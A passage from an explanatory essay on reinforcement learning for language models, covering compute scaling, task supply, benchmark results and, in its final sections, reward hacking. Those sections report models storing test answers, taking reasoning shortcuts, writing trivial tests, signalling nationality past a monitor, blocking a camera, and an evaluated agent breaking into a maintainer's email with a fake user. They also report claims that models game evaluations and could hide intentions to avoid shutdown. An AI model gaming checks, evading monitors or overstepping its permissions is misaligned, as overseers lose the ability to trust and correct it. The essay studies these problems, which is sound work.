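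3. Other estimates suggest that 1,000 times the compute for answering is worth about 100 times the compute for pretraining, which is roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Matching such a step with rewards alone would therefore take about 1,000,000 times the compute.

At first, reward training could still be scaled up at little extra cost because developers had spent so little on it. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, which is a 5.5-fold increase. Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached equal spending in July 2025, and that the low-cost gains would end after one more tenfold increase.

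### How well the argument has held up

If rewards were always 10,000 times less informative than text, the curve of performance against the logarithm of compute would shift sideways but keep its slope. The slope gets shallower only if the disadvantage grows during training, which could happen if attempts get longer. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total compute grows with the square of that number. Then 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the attempts, which halves the slope. R1-Zero's answers did get much longer during training, so this probably explains some of what Ord saw, though not a millionfold gap.

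In its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, accepts that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every use. But it points out that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 chart, and that Ord's slopes come from few data points. Better algorithms also change the slope. Khatri and colleagues found that ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as a GRPO recipe.

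The reply also argues that the cost of using a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost.

I find the reply's point about algorithms the most damaging to the millionfold estimate, which assumes that developers keep using much the same recipe.

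With the less precise arithmetic, for instance, the fitted ceiling was 0.52, so extra compute alone would not have reached the 0.61 achieved with a small technical fix.

Ord's more modest claim, that each equal gain requires multiplying the compute again, is better supported. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that, as reward training of a released model continued, success on the practice tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, both for single attempts and for at least one success in 16. Accuracy on held-out tasks also rose smoothly. The gains were therefore predictable and didn't come from narrowing what the model could do, but each equal gain took more training steps than the last. Released models have also kept improving quickly since Ord wrote, which is evidence against a sudden stop, though developers rarely publish how much of the improvement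 came from rewards.

### Who makes the tasks

A model learns nothing from a problem it always solves, so more compute is useful only with more tasks. For office work and software, each task needs a prompt, a grader and an environment, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program or a shopping site. In early 2026 Barber and Denain described the trade in these tasks and environments in an Epoch AI newsletter, based on input from 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers. The suppliers include specialist start-ups and older data companies such as Surge and Mercor. AI developers also build environments themselves, and some work with the companies whose software they want their agents to use.

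| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000, and rarely $20,000 for complex software work |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a product like Slack | About $300,000 |
| Supply contract | Hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars per quarter |

The price for website copies comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train its ChatGPT agent. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, enough for a million tasks at $1,000 each. That is still small compared with spending on compute, since Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

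Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers should pay more per task. They assume 64 attempts at a task per training run, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, for a total of $480. If five runs reuse the task, the compute costs $2,400, so a developer who saves a few hundred dollars on a badly made task wastes more than that in compute. The logic is sound, but they sell expensive tasks, and they value compute at the price xAI charged its customers, which may be well above what it costs a developer.

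Task quality is hard to maintain at scale. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that it takes many rounds of checking to stop models from cheating a grader. Tasks also have to suit the model's current ability, so people are in effect building a curriculum by hand around what the model can already sometimes solve. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

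People who write training tasks and graders bring back human knowledge that the learning algorithm leaves out. One founder said that expertise in the subject matters more for this work than skill in machine learning. Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians to prepare training data on health. Unlike the hand-written rules that Sutton criticised, a grader defines success without prescribing how to achieve it. But expert labour doesn't get cheaper every year as computing does. AlphaZero could practise without limit using the rules of chess, whereas each task in the example from Erdil and colleagues supports 320 attempts before someone has to write another.

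Models could write more of the tasks, as they did for programming puzzles in *Absolute Zero*. That works best where an interpreter or a proof checker can reject bad tasks automatically. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people often use AI to hastily build copies of websites for office software tasks, and that many of these copies are too buggy to be useful for training.

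## What the strongest deployed systems show

Outsiders can't retrain the leading AI companies' models with one ingredient removed, so most evidence about these systems comes from watching what they can do. OpenAI published one comparison that comes closer to an experiment.

### Human strategies against more training

In 2024 OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for high-school students. The system had ten hours to solve six problems, each divided into subtasks, with up to 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi with an early version of o3, the company's next reasoning model.

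OpenAI built o1-ioi by taking o1, which had already learned to reason through reward training, and continuing that training on hard programming problems. People then designed a procedure for choosing what to submit:

1. The model wrote 10,000 solutions for each subtask.
2. It wrote programs that produced 256 random test inputs, and other programs that checked whether those inputs were valid.
3. The system ran every solution on the inputs and grouped the solutions that gave identical outputs.
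4. It scored the solutions on a learned measure of quality, errors on the test inputs and failures on the contest's public examples. OpenAI tuned the weights by simulating earlier olympiads.
5. It submitted the best solution from the best group, starting with the hardest subtasks, and marked a group down each time it used a solution from it.

People designed almost none of o3's procedure for solving the problems. The model wrote 1,024 solutions to each whole problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that took the most computation to write. The gold medal threshold was about 360 points out of 600.

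| System | Submissions per problem | Points |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random choice | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, designed procedure | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3, most computation | 50 | 396 |

On Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, o1 had a rating of 1,673. Extra reward training on programming produced o1-ioi, which was rated 1,807. Adding human-designed strategies raised o1-ioi's rating to 2,214, a gain about three times as large as the one from the extra training. But o3 reached 2,724 without those strategies.

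o3 also developed its own version of one hand-designed step. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs.

OpenAI concludes that large-scale reinforcement learning alone can achieve the best results in coding and reasoning, but this goes further than the evidence. o3 had much more reward training than o1-ioi, and the version that attempted the olympiad problems also had newer training data. OpenAI didn't report o3's score with o1-ioi's designed strategies, or o1-ioi's score after as much training as o3. The comparison therefore shows that more training can more than make up for missing strategies, but it doesn't show that the strategies are useless. "Alone" also leaves out pretraining. Checking a fast program against a slow one is a standard trick among competitive programmers, so the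 base model's training data probably described it many times.

Pretraining probably explains little of the difference between o1 and o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* reports that both were built on GPT-4o.

Weaker models still benefit from designed strategies. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Their method generates many solutions, groups them by behaviour, ranks them and submits from each group in turn, much as o1-ioi did. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a system that runs up to 50 rounds per subtask, generates 40 candidates in each and gives the model the official verdicts on its earlier submissions. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in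 Coding Competitions* (September 2026) still combined reward training with synthetic examples, imitation and repeated refinement of answers. Sutton's bitter lesson would predict this pattern.

### How developers train current models

The leading American companies publish few details of their training. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after a security incident, so OpenAI still uses reward training, but the post doesn't describe the rewards.

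Chinese developers are more open. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters that StepFun rated on a par with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Most of the ingredients are not outcome rewards:

| Ingredient | What StepFun did | Outcome reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trained the network to predict 17.2 trillion tokens | No |
| Mid-training | Extended this to longer inputs and added synthetic data | No |
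| Fine-tuning | Had the model imitate 871,000 examples, then about 30,000 expert-level chemistry solutions and some arithmetic | No |
| Merging specialists | Trained experts in separate fields with rewards, then had one model imitate their best answers | Only in training the experts |
| Code, logic and following instructions | Rewarded answers that passed rule-based checks | Yes |
| Science and mathematics | Had another model verify answers | Yes, as far as that model is reliable |
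| Open-ended requests | Had a judge compare each response with a fixed reference response | No, a predicted preference |
| Research reports | Had a language model grade them against a rubric | No, a judge's opinion |
| Attempts that ran out of room | Replaced the missing result with an estimate of future reward | No, a predicted outcome |

A reasoning model judges open-ended responses by estimating the chance that each one is better than the reference. The reward is that estimate minus a penalty for length. Responses with invented citations or overconfident claims receive no reward. StepFun also trained another model to detect when the judge's verdict was right but its reasoning was bad. Preferences were a major part of the training. One batch of reasoning problems had 256 prompts with 16 attempts each, and one batch of preference tasks had 512 prompts with 8 attempts each, so each batch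 had 4,096 attempts.

StepFun reports that training with verifiable rewards raised Step 3.5 Flash's scores by 3.2 points on a test of olympiad mathematics, 6.1 on Codeforces problems and 10.6 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. R1-Zero gained 62 points on the AIME, but it started from a base model. Step 3.5 Flash had already imitated hundreds of thousands of good answers, so its smaller gains don't mean that rewards have become less useful. The recipe suggests that some of those answers came from specialists that had learned from rewards, which makes it hard to separate the contributions of imitation and reward.

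*Nemotron-Cascade 2*, from Nvidia, combines reinforcement learning on one subject after another with on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, but a teacher model gives feedback on each token, which is far more detailed than an outcome reward.

### Unfamiliar games and freelance work

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. An agent has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning, and it scores higher the fewer actions it takes compared with people. When the foundation introduced the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1%.

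By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Changing the software around Astra to a setup adapted to OpenAI's models raised its score to 100%. OpenAI had also raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, with two settings that let it keep its previous reasoning and compress a long history.

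This is much better evidence of flexibility than another mathematics exam, because the agent can't recall the rules of a game it has never seen. But the games resemble one another, and developers can practise on the public ones. A high score shows that an agent can figure out how a small artificial world with clear feedback works, as AdA did in simpler form.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is closer to ordinary work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation, 3D modelling and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. People then judge whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

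The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is a large improvement on varied jobs that have no simple answer checker, though Fable 5.2 still fails on most projects.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

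### How long a task can agents finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of task they can complete. Length means the time that a skilled person needs, not the time that the agent spends. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the time for some tasks that lack reliable results.
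2. Each agent attempts each task six times. A program scores most of the attempts, and people review any that look like cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve has the form

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

where t is the length of the task, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose that h is 27 hours and b is 1. The agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A long horizon is therefore compatible with frequent failures on fairly short tasks.

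In March 2025, the best model's time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Two reanalyses suggest that the trend in time horizons is more reliable than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed doubling times by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks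 that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Growth from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold, and today's models are well past the range where difficulty barely rises with task length.

METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they come with complete instructions. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

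### Research work inside OpenAI

A follow-up to OpenAI's September post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of November, covers work that the company's own researchers gave to agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates of success without human intervention:

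| Task length for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's type of curve to these four percentages allows a rough comparison with METR's results. The task length at which agents succeed half the time rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over 2 hours in October, but the length at which they succeed 80% of the time rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. On this estimate, OpenAI's agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones. The 80% figures are an extrapolation, since each curve is fitted to only two points. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegated.

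Even the 2-hour figure is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. Errors in timing people are probably too small to explain the gap. The work itself differs more, because a METR task contains everything a newcomer needs to know, while a researcher's request may depend on months of earlier decisions. OpenAI's figure also excludes tasks that an agent finished with help, and such help is common. In the September post, OpenAI reported that over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

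In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from the same data that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do at work. Extrapolating METR's chart to September gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which Naam says is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. That makes the internal figure 12 minutes, close to the estimate above.

Naam is right that such extrapolations are a poor guide to dependable work, but the comparison somewhat understates the agents' ability. Some requests may be impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. If 15% of requests were like this, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The 80% horizon can then stay short even while agents improve quickly at the requests that can be completed.

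### Does strength follow the ease of checking?

If outcome rewards drive progress, models should be strongest at work that a program can check, and several findings fit this prediction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. In METR's November tests, models did much worse when a task required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed to be useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

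Ease of checking explains other results less well. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. Tests and speed measurements can check much of that code, so one would expect a higher success rate if only ease of checking mattered. Difficulty and knowledge of the company's systems probably matter more here. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sixteenfold in about a year, even though people have to judge the results.

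Programming and mathematics also differ from other work in more than how easily results can be checked. The internet contains an enormous amount of code and worked mathematics for pretraining, programmers are valuable customers, and developers have deliberately trained models for both subjects. Epoch AI found no comparable speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming that a computer can also score, and suggests this is because recent reward training hadn't focused on that kind of setup. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for comparison. If its explanation is correct, checkable work improves most when developers choose to train on something like it.

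Measurement is also biased toward tasks that a program can score, because they are easy to turn into benchmarks. The best-documented progress will therefore tend to be in checkable work, whether or not progress elsewhere is slower. The Remote Labor Index and METR's judgment tasks are valuable partly because they avoid this bias.

### How much of this is due to reward?

The timing suggests that reward training matters a lot. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year after reasoning models arrived. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of compute. Doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by November.

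But developers changed several other things over the same period. They pretrained new base models, and The Decoder suggests that GPT-5.5 could provide a better foundation for reasoning models than GPT-4o did. They also gave agents better tools and let them use more computation on each task. The changes reinforce one another, so the improvement shouldn't be divided into separate shares and added up. For example, a model that has learned through rewards to debug its own programs gains more from a tool that runs code and from extra time to use it.

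Comparing o1 with o3 is still the best guide, because they share a base model. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1 without the contest strategies. More reward training is the most likely main cause, though OpenAI didn't hold everything else constant. For the 2026 models, a proper test would train copies of one base model with different amounts of reward training, then give them the same tools and computation per task. No leading company seems to have published such a test for a current flagship model.

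### Is adapting within a conversation a form of learning?

An agent can improve during an ARC-AGI-3 game even though its parameters never change. Its input keeps a record of the actions it has tried and their results, which can affect its later choices. Researchers call this in-context learning.

This in-context learning meets part of Sutton's standard for learning from experience, because the information comes from the consequences of the agent's own actions and nobody shows it correct moves. However, it usually lasts only as long as the task, far short of the months or years that Silver and Sutton have in mind. An agent that has worked out a game starts the next session with the same network it had before playing.

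METR compares the people in its tests to new hires, who know little about the project. New hires learn the project over a few months, but an agent with no memory of earlier sessions starts each one without that knowledge. This may explain part of the gap between results on METR's tasks and on OpenAI's internal ones.

Developers can let an agent save notes for later tasks, and compressing a long history similarly preserves information within a task. Notes work well for facts, such as which server a team uses for its experiments, but less well for skills that depend on thousands of small judgments. AlphaZero's practice games changed its network, and no summary of those games would have let an untrained program play the same way.

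In-context learning arguably counts anyway. Pretraining and reward training may have produced a general ability to learn quickly, so that the agent doesn't need to change its parameters for most new problems. A good test would give an agent the same job for several months, with whatever memory its developers choose, and measure whether it gets better at new tasks in that job. ARC-AGI-3, the Remote Labor Index and METR's suite all test agents over shorter periods.

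## What outcome rewards leave unspecified

An outcome reward gives the same score to every attempt that reaches the right result, however it got there. In Go this hardly matters, because the rules prevent cheating and the only goal is to win. On most real tasks, people also care about the method and want a result that holds up beyond what the grader checked, but unintended behaviour that scores as well as the intended behaviour gets the same reward.

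### Three programs with the same score

Suppose the task is to write a program that adds up the positive multiples of 3 or 5 below n. The reward is 1 if the program gives the right totals for n = 10 and n = 15, and 0 otherwise.

| Program | n = 10 | n = 15 | n = 100 (not tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts each multiple once | 23 | 45 | 2,318 |
| Adds the multiples of 3 to the multiples of 5 | 23 | 45 | 2,633 |
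| Returns 23 if n is 10, and 45 otherwise | 23 | 45 | 45 |

Adding the two lists is an honest mistake that counts 15, 30 and so on twice, which changes the answer only when n is above 15. Storing the two expected answers is reward hacking. If four of eight attempts pass, GRPO gives each of the four an advantage of +1, whatever the mixture of these programs.

The base model therefore strongly influences which kind of passing program the trained model writes. Under the usual penalty for departing from the base model, the optimal policy raises the probability of every passing program by the same factor, so the ratio between any two stays the same. Suppose that on a hard problem the base model writes a correct program once in 1,000 attempts and a program with stored answers once in 50. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, the optimal policy passes the tests almost every time, up from 2.1%, but only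 about 5% of its programs are correct. Without the penalty, the ratio can shift further toward stored answers, because training reinforces the more common method more often. Hacking is thus most likely to take over on problems that the model can rarely solve correctly.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reproduces this problem in a task small enough to measure. A model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a rule in the prompt, but the checker looks only at the last pair. For any prompt, 1,024 answers receive full reward, though only one is correct.

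### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Outcome rewards also leave the reasoning in written solutions unspecified. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems in several ways. Some versions took the most common of 96 answers, while others chose among them using a reward model trained on either final answers or individual steps. People then checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each version.

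| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong answers (%) | Right answers with a wrong step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | Most common | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers only | Reward model (answers) | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model (answers) | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Rewards from the reward model (answers) | Reward model (answers) | 13.8 | 5.5 |
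| Imitation, then rewards for steps | Reward model (steps) | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Training on final answers alone produced correct answers nearly as often as imitation did, but with many more errors in the reasoning. The error rates are noisy. The 12.4% reasoning error rate would be 2.1% if a solution counted as wrong only when both raters found a mistake, and 22.8% if one rater was enough. The training method was a form of rejection fine-tuning, so GRPO might do somewhat better.

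Surprisingly, the reward model trained only on final answers agreed more closely with people's judgements of individual steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar effect. It trains a judge by rewarding only correct verdicts on whole solutions, and the judge also gets better at checking individual steps, because a judge that detects a bad step is more likely to predict that the final answer is wrong. This works only where bad steps usually lead to wrong answers.

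Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared feedback on each step with feedback on outcomes, using harder problems, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions by a model based on GPT-4, then used reward models to choose the best of many solutions. The reward model trained on step labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On 234 recent exam questions in science and mathematics, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes.

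Those two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, and those trained on step labels still performed better. They never used either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result shows that step feedback produces a better reward model but doesn't show whether it produces a better agent.

*PRIME* (2026) tests a reward that requires both a correct final answer and reasoning that a 120-billion-parameter model accepts. Compared with rewarding answers alone, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7%, and its AIME 2024 score from 21.0% to 29.6%. *PRIME* attributes the weaker results of outcome rewards to lucky guesses. The reasoning check may also have helped by giving the small model access to a much larger model's knowledge.

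Wrong reasoning also inflates pass@k, the share of problems a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested an outcome-trained 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024. Its pass@k kept rising with more attempts, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer backed by sound reasoning was much lower and levelled off at around 64 attempts.

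### How often strong models take shortcuts

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, August 2026) measured how often leading models reach correct answers by guessing, searching incompletely or recalling formulas without deriving them. The study collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of language models, calibrated on 300 expert-labelled solutions, judged which of the collected solutions replaced the essential step with a shortcut.

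Models used shortcuts to reach between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of their answers that counted as correct. Shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of all solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. This rise is consistent with models falling back on shortcuts when they can't solve a problem properly. When Ren and colleagues told three of the models not to use shortcuts and let them give up, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and sound fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%.

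These percentages are rough. Ren and colleagues call them lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified, but it also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered sound. If those error rates applied everywhere, the panel would overcount shortcuts whenever their true share was below about 30%, as it probably is for most of the stronger models. Some of the judgements are also debatable. In one example, the problem asked for six consecutive primes with a given product, and the model found them by searching near the sixth root of the product. The paper counts this as a shortcut, but a number has only one prime factorisation, so checking the product is enough to prove the answer correct.

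Outcome rewards can't be the only cause of shortcuts, since GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, had the highest rate of them. Newer versions mostly took fewer shortcuts. On a shared set of problems, the rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% over three GPT versions and from 20.7% to 13.4% over three Gemini versions. Claude Opus's rate fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over three versions, then rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8. All three companies have since released newer models.

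*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a more worrying problem than shortcuts in exam answers. In small simulated worlds, leading models earned a high visible reward while doing badly on safety objectives that the reward left out. The models had no training on those tasks, so fixing one training environment would not be enough to prevent this.

### When an agent can influence its own grade

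An agent that takes several steps can use the early ones to make the later ones easier to pass. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, studied this in three deliberately simple settings. In each one, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to cheat:

- Writing tests. A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for valid tests and for passing them. It learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, and its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests.
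- Loan decisions. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow was right only 70% of the time. The model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality noticed almost nothing.
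- Blocking a camera. An agent on a grid earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, minus 0.01 per move, and the episode ended when a camera saw the box go in. The agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both. If the honest route took 10 moves and the cheat took 25, they would earn 0.90 and 1.75.

In the two language-model experiments, the agent cheated even though it received rewards at each step, because ordinary training also credits an early step with the rewards that follow it. For example, writing a trivial test earns nothing extra at the time, but it raises the later reward for the program.

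MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) removes that link. It trains each step to maximise

$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only by taking steps that look sensible to the overseer. With the same feedback as before, MONA's programs earned less on the agent's own tests and did better on the separate ones. Its loan decisions ignored nationality and were about as accurate as they could be without it.

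The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a second, fixed model that read the rewritten application, the hidden signals returned. They also once accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still signalled nationality indirectly instead of stating it, probably because it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The starting policy had again influenced which of several rewarded behaviours the training reinforced.

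MONA loses much of the appeal of outcome rewards. AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

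### Other ways to narrow the gap

The easiest remedy is a better checker. Adding n = 100 to the tests in the earlier example would catch both faulty programs, and drawing new values of n at random would make stored answers useless. But designers have to anticipate what else could pass, which gets harder as tasks get more complex. For writing, where no test exists, the checker is usually another model. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) found that training a small model on scores from a list of criteria raised the repetition score of its stories from 11.5 to 13.6. Comparing stories in pairs and introducing the criteria gradually brought the score down to 7.5.

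Another remedy is to score individual steps, but *VeriGate* (2026) repeats DeepSeek's warning that agents can exploit a learned scorer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead proposes programmed checks, such as whether each operation returns the type of data it declares. These checks are much harder to exploit, but they work only for tasks that designers can break into well-defined operations, and a step can return the right type of data with the wrong contents.

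Human examples can supply some of what the reward omits. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles where they could also earn the reward by editing the file that tested them. Adding a second reward, learned from human demonstrations, nearly eliminated the tampering. Accuracy almost matched that of a model trained with a perfect checker, even though 10% of the demonstrations showed cheating. Imitation alone also led to little tampering, but it barely improved accuracy. However, the method makes training depend on human data again, and it would presumably fail if most of the demonstrations were bad.

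Developers can also train a model on a written description of how it should behave, alongside outcome rewards. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges responses against a list of principles, and developers use its judgements to help train the model. Principles can cover situations that no test covers. But part of the reward then depends on whether a response looks principled to the judge, and a model can learn to produce such responses without behaving well in other situations.

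### What goals does the training produce?

Researchers disagree about whether reward hacking is a collection of bad habits or an early sign of something worse. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human ratings and recently joined OpenAI's board, takes the second view. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he warned at the Hinton Lectures in November 2026 of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He argues that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading as they become more complex.

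Christiano's main example came from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a fake user to vouch for its request and broke into the maintainer's email. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, also reports Christiano's view that models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to be looking for. If so, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

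The GitHub incident shows that an agent may use forbidden means to finish a task, but not whether it was trying to maximise a reward or which part of its training was responsible. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training an agent with policy gradients doesn't inherently make reward its goal. A high reward strengthens whatever computation led to the action, but the reward only scales each update, and the network need not represent it at all.

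Turner proposes calling a model a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A model that stores test answers hasn't met that standard, because it may only have learned to make tests pass. In an Anthropic experiment from 2024, a model rewrote its own reward in well under 1% of trials, even after training that gradually encouraged cheating.

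There are two good objections to Turner's argument. Pretraining data includes text about rewards and about AI systems that pursue them, so training could strengthen an existing tendency to seek reward, as Turner has since accepted. A simple learning algorithm can also produce an agent that learns and plans for itself, as happened with AdA, and such an agent might plan to get more reward. Turner's argument therefore shows that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but not that it is unlikely. The argument is also only mildly reassuring, because an agent that habitually deceives graders is dangerous even if it isn't seeking reward.

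Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, is more pessimistic about the agents that Silver and Sutton want to build. An agent rewarded for improving someone's fitness, as measured by a step counter, could attach the counter to a paint shaker. Even with a perfect reward, the agent plans using its own learned estimates of value, which can differ from the reward in new situations. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug that their brains would find rewarding. Developers can usually switch off a misbehaving agent and correct the reward, but a sufficiently capable agent would anticipate this and hide its intentions.

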